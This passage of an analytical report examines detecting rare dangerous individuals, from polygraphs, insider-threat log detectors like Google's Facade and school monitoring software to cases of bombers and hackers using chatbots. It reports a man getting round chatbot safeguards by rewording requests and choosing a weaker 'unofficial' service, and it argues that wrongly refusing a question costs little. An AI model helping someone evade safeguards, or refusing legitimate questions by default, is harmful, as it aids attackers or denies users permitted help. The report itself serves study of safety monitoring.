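Polygraph examiners may in practice apply a different threshold from the one set on paper. In one experiment described by the National Research Council, six experienced interpreters used the same 30 polygraph charts to rate how likely each person was to be guilty. With the cutoff at the same point on the rating scale, the most cautious interpreter would have wrongly accused 27% of the innocent people, and the least cautious would have wrongly accused 76%.

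Agencies mostly seem to have chosen settings that flag few innocent people. The Defense Department reported that 290 people (3%) reacted significantly or gave substantive information in 8,784 counterintelligence examinations. The National Research Council inferred from this low rate that most major security threats who took the test would pass. It worried that officials treated a pass as clearing someone of suspicion, which could lead them to relax other precautions.

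It can also be unclear what counts as a success. Among the first 2,000 people tested at the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, 85 had reactions that called for more testing. All 85 then admitted to minor security infractions, which some officials took as proof that the test was highly accurate. But people had repeatedly told the National Research Council that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one minor infraction. Questioning 85 people who had passed might have produced just as many confessions. An AI company could make the same mistake if it flagged users for planning violence and counted every flagged user who had broken any rule as a correct detection.

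False alarms did serious harm. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, sometimes for years. The National Research Council also warned that screening could drive away skilled people whom the agencies needed. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening. The Energy Department later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

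The best argument for keeping the polygraph is that, even if it is inaccurate, people who believe in it may confess or never apply for the job. In one experiment, researchers gave students the answers to a classroom test in advance and later asked whether they had received them. Of the 20 students connected to a fake lie detector, 13 admitted it, compared with one of the 20 asked without the machine. The National Research Council found no direct research on whether polygraph screening deters spies, but thought it plausible that it does. An AI company might likewise deter some users from misuse by telling them it monitors conversations, but those users could easily switch to another model, whereas a spy who wants a particular laboratory's secrets has to work there.

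### What the software compares

Computer logs let an employer monitor everyone continuously. Monitoring programs record logins, emails, file copying, printing and web visits, and analysts turn these into counts and ratios, such as the share of a person's file activity that involves removable drives. Detection software then looks for activity that is unusual compared with a baseline. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) describes baselines based on a person's own behaviour at other times and on that of a peer group.

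Comparing employees' activity with their own past activity would flag an accountant who normally prints five pages a day and suddenly prints 400. This cannot work for new employees, who have no past activity to compare. It can also fail for long-serving staff. Young and colleagues point out that an insider who turns to malicious activity gradually can make that activity part of the baseline.

An employer can compare new employees with their colleagues from the first day, because the comparison uses the colleagues' past activity. The employer has to know the new employee's role, and the role has to be common enough to have a normal pattern. New employees may well cause more false alarms, because they also open files that their established colleagues no longer need.

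Software can also look for a known scenario. Young and colleagues built a sabotage detector that looks for technical staff who are openly hostile or whose circle of contacts is shrinking, and who then do things like open high-risk files or try to disable the monitoring program. The detector can't tell whether a newcomer's circle is shrinking, because it has no record of earlier contacts to compare, but an attempt to disable the monitoring is suspicious even on an employee's first day. Scenario detectors can therefore work on employees with no history, as long as the scenario doesn't depend on change and somebody has thought of it in advance.

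### Tests on a real company's logs

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the few tests on real employees. The test was part of Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The researchers had logs from about 5,500 people at an unnamed company, who each took roughly 1,000 actions a day. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, invented malicious activity based on case studies of real insiders and added it to the records of a few real employees. The red team withheld the details until the researchers had submitted their results.

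Many of the detectors ranked user-days, meaning one person's activity on one day. In September 2012 the red team altered 98 of more than 100,000 user-days, and those 98 belonged to 13 people. The table shows three detectors' results for that month. AUC, the area under the curve, is the same measure as the polygraph's accuracy index.

| Detector | AUC | Hits in top 50 | Hits in top 500 | Hits in top 5,000 |
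|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the person's own days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Comparison with all users on the same day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Scenario of a leader recruiting others to steal company secrets | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

Senator and colleagues concluded that comparison with each person's own days worked best, and it clearly had the highest AUC. But an analyst starts at the top of the list, and the first 500 user-days ranked by that comparison included only three of the 98 targets, fewer than with either of the other two comparisons. To find 72 of the targets, an analyst would have had to go through 5,000 user-days, about 4% of the month's total, and only 1.4% of those 5,000 were targets.

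This is mildly good news for detecting newcomers, because the detectors that did better near the top of the list can work with little or no personal history. But the scenario detector's result was partly luck, because the red team's main scenario that month was close to what it was designed to find: three insiders conspiring to steal company secrets and start a rival firm. A detector based on web addresses did slightly worse than chance, since the invented insiders did little on the web.

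Young and colleagues extended the tests to eight months and 27 cases covering 13 scenarios. They combined many detectors into one score, whose AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 depending on the month. The best single detector kept changing, so nobody could have picked the right one in advance. Combining detectors is sensible when nobody knows what the next insider will do, but in the worst month the combined score rated the normal user-day as more suspicious than the malicious one in more than a quarter of random pairs.

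### Why synthetic data makes detection look easy

Few companies will share logs like these, so most researchers have used the CERT dataset, which contains synthetic emails, logins, web visits and file accesses from a fictional organisation. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer described how the dataset's makers generated such data and acknowledged that synthetic data has limitations. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which proposes a replacement, CERT remains the standard benchmark.

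The *Dataset and Source Code* page for ChimeraLog, a newer synthetic dataset, reports that existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on ChimeraLog. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number, and a perfect score is 1. ChimeraLog's data comes from AI models acting as employees, so even 0.83 may overstate how well the detectors would work on real employees.

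This is partly because simulated honest employees are too predictable. The normal activity in the CERT data comes from random sampling based on assumed probabilities. Real people cover for a sick colleague, change projects or spend an afternoon reading old documents out of curiosity, any of which can look like an anomaly. *Chimera* (2025), the paper that introduced ChimeraLog, found that CERT's patterns of activity looked normal but that the content of its logs carried little meaning, so software that reads what people write would learn very little from them. The malicious activity is also narrow, since *OrgForge-IT* notes that the CERT data contains no social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

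F1 also depends on the share of test cases that are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious cases and wrongly flags one innocent case in 10,000. If 1% of the test cases are malicious, 99% of its flags are correct and its F1 is 0.99. In a company where one case in 100,000 is malicious, only 9% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A real company's less predictable staff would probably lower that figure further.

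### Google's detector

The most informative recent test comes from Google, which has used a system called Facade since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which checks whether a particular kind of employee would normally open a particular document, database table or internal website.

Facade represents each document by the people who have opened it before, and each employee mainly by the colleagues who share their meetings, code reviews, managers or budget unit. One neural network turns the employee's details into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the document. The further apart the two lists are, the more suspicious the access.

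Google had too few real attacks to train on, so the researchers made artificial ones by pairing one person's access with another person's details. The networks learned to tell these mismatches from real accesses. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, this training ranks each access by its lift:

Lift = P(access | this kind of employee) ÷ P(access)

Opening a document is suspicious when its lift is low, meaning that people in the employee's part of the company open it less often than staff in general do. Opening a rarely used document is therefore not suspicious in itself.

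The networks never use a person's identity, so they can score someone who joined after training ended. Google updates employees' details daily. A newcomer may have had no meetings or code reviews yet but already has a manager and a budget unit. Using the person's place in the organisation chart instead of the missing history is probably the best existing way to screen an insider without one.

For the test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks trying to find sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for a new device or unpublished AI research. Google has more than 100,000 full-time staff, plus contractors. Analysts would have found three or four of the 15 by investigating the ten most suspicious people each day. This assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they investigate.

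Over 14 days that is 140 investigations, of which 2% to 3% would have found an attacker. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of at least about 150, roughly three times that of the hypothetical polygraph at its strictest setting, which catches a similar share. This is impressive for a test on a real workforce, but the method still misses 11 or 12 of the 15 attackers, even though the volunteers had two weeks to give themselves away.

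A single act is harder to find. The most suspicious access in the exercise ranked among the top three in a million. Google's logs contain about 10 billion events a year even after the researchers remove duplicates, so three in a million is about 80 events a day. Kantchelian and colleagues found that continuously checking single events required too many resources, so they grouped each person's activity over seven days. Many of the volunteers' actions, such as looking someone up in the company directory, were too ordinary for Facade or an analyst to recognise as part of an attack.

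Facade cannot catch employees who steal files they need for their own work, and Google relies on other defences for that. It also doesn't work for accounts without coworkers, such as those of automated services. The paper reports that Facade uncovered several serious, previously unknown incidents in its first weeks of use, but it doesn't say how many, or how many real insiders Facade has missed since.

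### The critical path

Another approach starts with the insider's life. Shaw and Sellers (2015) argue that insiders tend to follow similar paths in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in a CIA journal. The path starts with predispositions. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* lists these as including personality and psychiatric problems, earlier violations and risky social contacts. Stress then raises the risk, and the person begins to behave in ways that worry others, similar to the warning behaviours of attackers. Often the organisation responds badly, and the insider then acts.

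For example, an engineer with a record of breaking minor rules might miss a promotion during a divorce, then start quarrelling with colleagues and staying late without a reason. If the manager ignores this or humiliates the engineer in front of the team, the grievance may grow. Arranging leave or a transfer might end the matter. The account is useful largely because it includes the organisation's response, which is the part an employer can change.

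This account is more persuasive than its evidence justifies. Shaw and Sellers drew on empirical studies and detailed case reports of people who had committed hostile acts. These can show what those people had in common, but not how many employees go through a divorce and resent their manager without ever committing such an act. Hardship was a poor warning sign in the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, and the same could be true among employees. Knowing that damage followed also makes it easy to judge an organisation's response as poor.

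Applying the critical path depends on people who know the employee. A manager may know about a promotion, and a colleague may know about a divorce and notice a change of mood. Even they would find it hard to judge someone who arrived last week, though an employer can at least ask for references.

### What a chatbot provider can borrow

The table below gives a rough judgement, based on how each method works, of what remains when the person is new.

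| Method | New employee | New chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the person's own past | Fails until there is a past | Fails |
| Comparison with peers | Works if the role is known and common | Mostly fails, because the role is usually unknown |
| Detector for a known scenario | Works if the scenario needs no history | Works if the scenario fits in one conversation |
| Critical path | Partly works, through background checks and colleagues | Works only if the user describes their life |

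An employer knows what its employees' jobs require. A question about growing bacteria is normal from a microbiologist but odd from someone in payroll, and an AI provider usually doesn't know which of them is asking. The user may mention a job, but could easily be lying. Faking a role is harder at Google, where an employee would have to arrange meetings or code reviews with unfamiliar people, who might wonder why. Business accounts are a partial exception, because the employer knows each user's role and could compare it with their questions itself.

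Facade also discards unusual accesses when several people with similar coworkers make similar ones at about the same time, because those people probably share a business reason. A provider could similarly give less weight to an alarming question that thousands of people ask on the day a crime documentary comes out. But Kantchelian and colleagues justify discarding these accesses by assuming that compromising several employees is much harder than compromising one. Opening several chatbot accounts is easy, so a provider would need to be careful about which accounts it counts as separate people.

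The lessons about thresholds also apply to AI providers, and their scale makes the problem worse. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one of 10 million users is planning serious violence. With a signal as strong as the polygraph's at its strictest setting, about one in 200,000 flagged users would be a planner. With one as strong as Facade's, it would be roughly one in 60,000. An employer can follow up on a flag by talking to the person, asking a manager or checking whether a project explains the access. An AI provider can do little of this without contacting someone outside its own company.

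The National Research Council also pointed out that a threshold that flags more people makes sense where wrongly flagging someone does little harm, as in screening some job applicants. An AI provider likewise does little harm by wrongly refusing to answer one question.

Employees also generally accept monitoring of their work accounts as a condition of the job, and the employer can explain the rules to them. Even so, Google excludes personal accounts, general browsing and private meetings from Facade's monitoring, and checks that the system does not flag some categories of staff disproportionately. Chatbot users have agreed to terms of service, but many discuss their health, their marriages and their low moods. To have context on a new user similar to what Facade has on a new employee, a provider would have to find out where the user works and who they know. Most users would probably find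 that much more intrusive than a scan of what they typed.

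## School software that scans pupils' messages

Many American schools already use software similar to what an AI provider would need to catch one-off misuse. Programs such as Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon and Lightspeed Alert scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices, nearly all of it harmless, and alert adults to possible violence or self-harm. A pupil with no earlier record can set off an alert. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites a survey in which 88% of teachers said their school used some kind of monitoring software. Unlike an AI provider, a school knows who the pupil is and can usually talk to them the same day.

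### From a typed sentence to an alert

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) compared the websites of 14 companies that sell this software to schools. For most of the services, the school gives the company access to pupils' accounts or installs its software on school laptops. The software scans emails, documents, searches and other activity, and when it finds something worrying it sends school staff an alert with the pupil's name and the flagged text. Ten of the companies said they used AI for this, and the other four did not explain their method. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, wherever they were, and six covered at least some activity on personal accounts.

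At some companies, staff check an alert before the school sees it. O'Daffer and colleagues found human review teams at six of the 14 and listed Gaggle among those without one, apparently by mistake. Gaggle says its Safety Team evaluates each incident, and The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022) describes a case in which Gaggle employees saw a pupil writing about suicide in a Google document and told the school.

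School staff then decide whether to speak to the pupil, ring the parents or call the police. This is harder at night. Ten of the companies send after-hours alerts to staff the school has chosen, and two of them, Gaggle and Netsweeper, said they contacted the police themselves "as needed". Some districts ask local police to check on the pupil at home, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. In a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 37% of teachers at schools that monitor pupils outside school hours said the police received alerts directly, so an officer may read a message before anyone who knows the pupil does.

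State law can also take the decision away from the school. A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police.

### How many alerts were about something real

Companies do not publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from schools that keep their own records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework.

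That gives a positive predictive value of a little over a third, far better than the one in 113 in the earlier example of a violence classifier. But the Lawrence figure counts anything officials thought worth following up, which is much more common than a planned attack. Officials there also said the software had detected "dozens" of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If that means 50, and all of them fell within those ten months, they made up about 4% of alerts. The share that involved a plan to hurt someone else must be smaller, and nobody has published it. Sensitivity can't be calculated from the records either, because a district does not know which pupils in danger the software missed.

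In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Lurye reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Those 72 cases, about one alert in seven, are not necessarily correct detections. Somebody was worried enough to act, but it is not known what the pupil would have done otherwise, and the figures do not separate suicide risk from violence. The examination can also do harm. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that a very large number of children remember it as traumatic.

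Alert rates vary widely between districts. Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district, in a single year, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an Associated Press investigation republished by Value the Markets. Polk County's figures work out at about one alert a year for every 800 pupils, a rate some 80 times lower, probably partly because its safety officers heard only about the more serious alerts. At Vancouver's arts school, about one pupil in four set off an alert, and the principal called in one girl over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

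Gaggle reported 98,611 alerts of one category nationally in a single school year, of which 22,438 concerned violence against others. O'Daffer and colleagues cite a 2024 Washington Post count of 413 school shootings since the Columbine massacre of 1999, or about 17 a year. Even if all 17 had happened at schools that used Gaggle, there would have been roughly 1,300 alerts about violence for each shooting. The comparison is unfair to Gaggle because many of its alerts must concern fights and lesser threats, and because the Post's count would not include a shooting that an alert prevented. It still suggests that alerts about violence rarely concern the kind of attack that led many schools to buy the software.

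### What a false alarm can cost

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Fairview, Tennessee, was chatting with classmates through her school account. They teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and when one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, the authorities interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let her parents talk to her until the next day. Her mother says the girl spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

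The school board argued that state law obliged officials to suspend her and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. According to ProPublica, federal judge Aleta Trauger wrote that this reading "leads to absurdity", and in November 2024 she allowed the lawsuit to continue. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, also blamed the school's response and said he wished the school had treated the message as a "teachable moment". He has a point, since a teacher who read the whole chat and spoke to the girl could have settled the matter in minutes. But a company that sells alerts to schools in a state with such a law can foresee that some alerts will lead to arrests.

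In Marana, Arizona, a boy was at home drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes, including one that he would shoot up the school unless he got a better grade, which he read aloud to his mother. He never sent or saved it. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) reports that the principal called his mother in less than an hour, and that the school suspended him despite her explanation and his clean disciplinary record. The family's lawsuit is in state court. Most people type things they would never send, so scanning drafts intrudes more on private thought than scanning sent messages does, and it probably flags more words that nobody meant.

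Monitoring also reveals some pupils' sexuality without their consent. In the same 2022 research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Many classmates may be reporting the same outing, so the share of pupils outed is lower than 29%, perhaps much lower. Outing can seriously harm a teenager whose family is hostile, and monitoring can out pupils who have not threatened anybody.

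Monitoring may also stop pupils from writing honestly. About half of the students surveyed by the Center for Democracy & Technology were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew the school was monitoring them, as were more than six in ten of those with a learning difference or physical disability. Discomfort was higher in a later poll by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), although fewer students and teachers reported that incidents had gone to the police. How comfortable pupils say they are may not match what they actually write. But a pupil who is thinking about suicide or violence has more reason than most to keep quiet, so monitoring that everyone knows about could miss more of the people it is meant to find.

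The alerts are sensitive records. Reporters for the Associated Press and The Seattle Times found that they could open screenshots of flagged writing without a password. According to Newsday, Gaggle has since begun requiring a login after 72 hours and says the links must stay open until then so that a school's emergency contacts can respond quickly at night.

Courts have not settled how much of this scanning is lawful. Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. In April 2026 a federal judge, Kathryn Vratil, let free-speech claims under the First Amendment and unreasonable-search claims under the Fourth proceed against the district, but dismissed the claims of pupils who had already graduated. The district had by then replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, but she ruled that the switch did not protect it from the lawsuit, according to The Lawrence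 Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*.

Vratil later ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees because it had delayed handing over public records. Schneider (2026) writes in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a jury trial is due in January 2027. In Texas, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, sued a school district for records about the district's monitoring, and a court sided with the district in March 2026. Outsiders may therefore have to wait some time for more figures like those from Lawrence.

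### The lives the companies say they save

Schools and companies reply that the benefits justify the harms. Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, told the Associated Press that the software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". A counsellor in Vancouver said that even a minor alert lets her meet a pupil she might not have met before. This argument is a good defence of false alarms that end in a friendly conversation, but a much weaker defence of sending the same alerts to the police.

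The companies' figures for lives saved are weak evidence. According to THE Journal's *Online Student Monitoring Platform Prevents Suicides* (2019), Gaggle said that schools using its service had saved 722 pupils who were planning or attempting suicide in the 2018–19 school year. Counting them all as lives saved assumes that all would otherwise have died, but most people who attempt suicide survive. GoGuardian (2025) said that Beacon had "prevented" an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm. According to a footnote, this is the number of at-risk students whom Beacon's alerts brought to schools' attention.

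GoGuardian also points to Neosho, a Missouri district that averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and had none in the next four years. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, because if the true rate had stayed at two a year, the chance of four years without a suicide would have been about one in 3,000. But by GoGuardian's account the earlier rate was 30 times the national average, and a rate that extreme tends to fall whatever a district does. Neosho also introduced community programmes to meet pupils' physical and emotional needs. And a company choosing a district to feature in its advertising will pick one where things went well.

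The best evidence for the software is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint. It used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in youth suicide rates between 65 counties with sustained Beacon use and 1,236 others. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, after adjustment for region and demographics.

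A difference that large is worth taking seriously, but its size is also a reason for caution. Not every young person in a county attends a school with Beacon. If half did, Beacon would have had to prevent more than half of the suicides among those pupils to lower the county's rate by 26%. That seems like a lot for software whose main effect is to alert an adult. Counties that bought Beacon may also have spent more on counsellors or recovered faster from the pandemic. The preprint includes the caveat that "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian (2025) uses the words "we analyzed" to describe the research, so the company may well have been involved.

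Bark, another provider, has data on more than five million children. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used Bark's data, but it measured suicide-related behaviour by severe alerts from Bark's own system. Such a study can show which earlier alerts tend to precede a severe one, but not whether alerting a school keeps anyone safe.

### Whether the software prevents attacks

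No controlled study has found that these programs reduce attacks. The Associated Press investigation found no independent research showing that they lower suicide rates or reduce violence, and O'Daffer and colleagues describe a similar lack of evidence. This doesn't prove that the software fails, since some alerts may well have stopped an attack without the public hearing about it.

A trial that counted shootings would also be close to impossible. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools and 17 shootings a year, so in a trial with 1,000 monitored schools and 1,000 unmonitored ones, there would be about one shooting in each group every six years. Researchers could more realistically count what staff find, such as a weapon, a named target or a written plan, when they follow up an alert about violence. Districts could start this count with the records they have. According to K-12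 Dive, the research organisation RAND has already advised districts to track what happens to pupils after a suicide alert.

### Chatbots on school laptops

School software now also monitors some pupils' conversations with AI models. GoGuardian announced in 2025 that Beacon could scan chats on sites including ChatGPT and Gemini for signs of self-harm or harm to others. That autumn, a 13-year-old in DeLand, Florida, used a school laptop to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. Gaggle's system alerted the campus police officer, who arrested him, according to Euronews' *Florida teenager arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill his friend* (2025). The boy said he was joking.

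A single question triggered the alert, which reached an officer who could find the boy at once. OpenAI would have had the same words but perhaps not his name or school. A school, which knows both, could ask his teachers and the friend what was going on before anyone arrested him. But an officer who receives the alert directly may act before anyone has asked. Arrests are still happening, and WFTV's *Mainland High student arrested for typing threat against Donald Trump* (2026) describes how police arrested a girl at another Florida school in October 2026 after a monitoring program flagged a typed threat against President Trump.

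The software is also easy to avoid. Only five of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied said they monitored any activity on pupils' own phones, so a pupil who was serious about an attack and knew about the monitoring could ask a chatbot on their own phone instead.

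## Bombings and hacking by novices who used chatbots

When adults use a chatbot on their own phones, no school or employer receives an alert, and the police usually learn of the chats only after an attack or an arrest. Most early cases of AI-assisted bombing and hacking became public this way. Of seven cases from 2023 to 2026 (two bombings in the United States, four hacking cases in Japan and one that Anthropic described), only two clearly involved a novice, fewer than one would expect from the headlines.

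### The Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army master sergeant, stopped a rented Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks and fuel outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself just before it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries, and the hotel was almost undamaged, according to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025).

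Livelsberger was probably closer to a novice with explosives than his career suggests. He was a Green Beret, a member of the army's special forces, and had served twice in Afghanistan, but he asked ChatGPT basic questions about explosives and bought a different product from the one he thought he was buying. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said in a briefing covered in KTNV's *Investigators* (2025) that Livelsberger had no criminal history and that neither the FBI nor the local police had come across him before.

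He asked ChatGPT at least 17 questions within an hour, in plain English and without the usual tricks for getting around its safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*. The questions covered how much explosive he would need, how to set it off, where to buy fireworks and guns, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, and how to buy a gun without giving his identity. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) dates the questions to the day before he rented the truck. He wrote in his journal that he picked it up on 28 December, so anyone who noticed the questions would have had about five days to act.

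ChatGPT answered at least some of his questions. OpenAI later said that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. In that statement, OpenAI did not say whether a classifier had flagged the conversation, or mention a ban like the one it had imposed on the Tumbler Ridge attacker before that shooting. When reporters asked whether an agency could have flagged the questions, McMahill said he did not believe anyone had that capability.

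The explosion led police to him. The truck contained his military ID and a phone, according to Michigan Public's *Cybertruck driver had likely self-inflicted gunshot wound to the head, sheriff says* (2025). Within a week, investigators had found the questions he had asked ChatGPT.

How much ChatGPT helped is less clear than the early coverage implied. McMahill called the use of AI a "game-changer", and Tom's Hardware described ChatGPT as instrumental because it had told Livelsberger what he needed to know to set off the explosives. But an official from the federal explosives agency told the same briefing that several things could have started the explosion and that investigators could not confirm or rule out any of them, so Livelsberger may never have depended on ChatGPT's answer. Some of the explosives also failed to detonate. OpenAI has an interest in playing down its product's role, but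 its point about public information is reasonable. A patient person with a search engine could probably have found the same answers, so ChatGPT most likely saved him some time.

Most of the questions would have looked ordinary on their own. Many Americans buy fireworks legally, and one would expect them to ask about fireworks in the last week of December. The question about Arizona law looks sinister only because we now know that Livelsberger first planned to attack the glass skywalk at the Grand Canyon, in Arizona. But the combination stood out, because within an hour he asked about quantities, ways of setting off explosives and a gun that nobody could trace to him. A reviewer who saw the whole hour of questions should have been worried, although a crime novelist might also ask all of these things in one sitting.

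### The Palm Springs clinic bombing

News reports often mention the Las Vegas case together with the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. Guy Edward Bartkus, who was 25 and believed that people should not be born without their consent, set off a car bomb that killed him and injured four others. An FBI official said it was probably the largest bombing scene Southern California had seen.

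Bartkus was not a novice. Law enforcement sources described him as a longtime rocket builder skilled in assembling explosive devices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). He had posted videos of homemade explosives going back six years. KTVZ reported that his father remembered only model rockets, stink bombs and smoke bombs, but had not seen him for a decade.

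Federal prosecutors alleged that Bartkus also had help from Daniel Park, a man he had met on online forums, who supplied him with about 270 pounds of a chemical used in explosives. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) report in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* that Park had bought the chemical in several transactions since 2022, and that the two men spent about two weeks experimenting in Bartkus's garage.

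The FBI had not known of either man, though it thought Bartkus might have had contact with other agencies, according to OPB's *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025). Fox News (2025) searched public records immediately after the attack and found no criminal record for Bartkus.

In late January, three days before Park came to stay, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Ding and colleagues write that the conversation was mainly about making the blast as strong as possible. The bombing followed almost four months later, compared with five days in Las Vegas.

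CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) noted that officials did not name the application, so outsiders cannot ask the company whether it refused or flagged anything, and the prosecutors' summary doesn't make this clear either. Investigators found Bartkus through the bombing itself. They matched DNA from the scene to him and recovered a phone he had set up to film the blast.

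The chatbot probably helped Bartkus and Park very little, because Bartkus had years of practice and Park's home contained handwritten notes on explosives, including a recipe similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The chatbot may have helped them improve a mixture, but investigators could not conclusively establish what the bomb was made of. According to Newsday (2025), Park died in custody weeks after his arrest, so no court will test the allegations against him.

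A chemistry student or a quarry worker might ask about the same materials. Wanting the strongest possible blast is more suspicious, though people who enjoy explosions on video want that too. The combined evidence was damning, but it was spread across several companies. An AI provider had the questions, chemical sellers had the orders, and video sites had six years of footage of homemade explosives. ABC7's *Palm Springs police chief believes others may have known* (2025) reported that the chief, Andy Mills, thought others might have known of the plan from what Bartkus posted. If so, Bartkus resembled the many earlier attackers who leaked their intentions. To combine such evidence itself, an AI company would need every user's shopping records and social media accounts, which is a lot of data to collect in order to find one bomber.

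### A beginner and five teenagers in Japan

Ryuki Hayashi, from Kawasaki, Japan, is the clearest example of a novice among the people publicly named. He used chatbots to help him write ransomware around March 2023. The security company Trend Micro reported in *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024) that he had never worked in IT and that his arrest was the first in Japan for making malware with generative AI. The Japan Times (2024) quoted him saying he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI.

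His only reported trouble with the police before that arrest was over a fraudulent SIM-card contract in March 2024, a year after he wrote the ransomware. The chatbots' providers therefore probably had no reason to suspect him when he asked his questions. He hid his purpose when asking for the information needed to lock files and demand a ransom, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024).

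Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that Hayashi got around safeguards by rewording his requests, and that he said the code took him less than six hours. Prosecutors said he had used an "unofficial version" of ChatGPT. Trend Micro adds that he reportedly knew about the official service's protections and deliberately chose tools with weaker ones. If an unofficial service passes its customers' requests to a large provider, the provider may see only the service's account, with Hayashi's requests mixed in with other customers'.

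Nobody seems to have noticed the program for a year. Police found it on a computer they had seized from his home in the SIM-card case. In October 2024 a court gave him a three-year sentence, suspended for four years, for creating it.

The AI probably made a large difference, since a man with no training would have struggled to write such a program in a day. But a ransomware attacker also has to get the program onto a victim's computers and collect the money without being caught, and Hayashi was convicted only of writing the program.

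The teenagers in three later cases did much more damage and also knew more. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) describes three boys who allegedly used ChatGPT to develop a program that signed up for contracts with Rakuten Mobile, a phone company, with login details they had bought online. According to Trend Micro, the program was the boys' own and they used AI to make it faster. The boys had met through online games, according to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among children in Japan* (2025).

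A 17-year-old from Osaka admitted to attacking the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés, with a program he had made using ChatGPT, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). He told investigators that it was fun to find vulnerabilities in systems, which suggests he was not a beginner. Digital Watch's *Japanese high-schooler suspected of hacking net-cafe chain using AI* reports that the program sent the company's servers about 7.24 million commands.

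The most recent arrests, in June and July 2026, were of a 15-year-old who had attacked Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. Antoniuk's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* reports that he had taught himself to program and found the flaw by studying the service's network traffic. Hiru News reported that he told police he had written the code himself and, because it ran slowly, had used ChatGPT to finish it in another programming language. He seems to have found the flaw, which was the hard part, without AI, though he may have exaggerated his skill.

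| | Rakuten Mobile | Kaikatsu Club | Bandai Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
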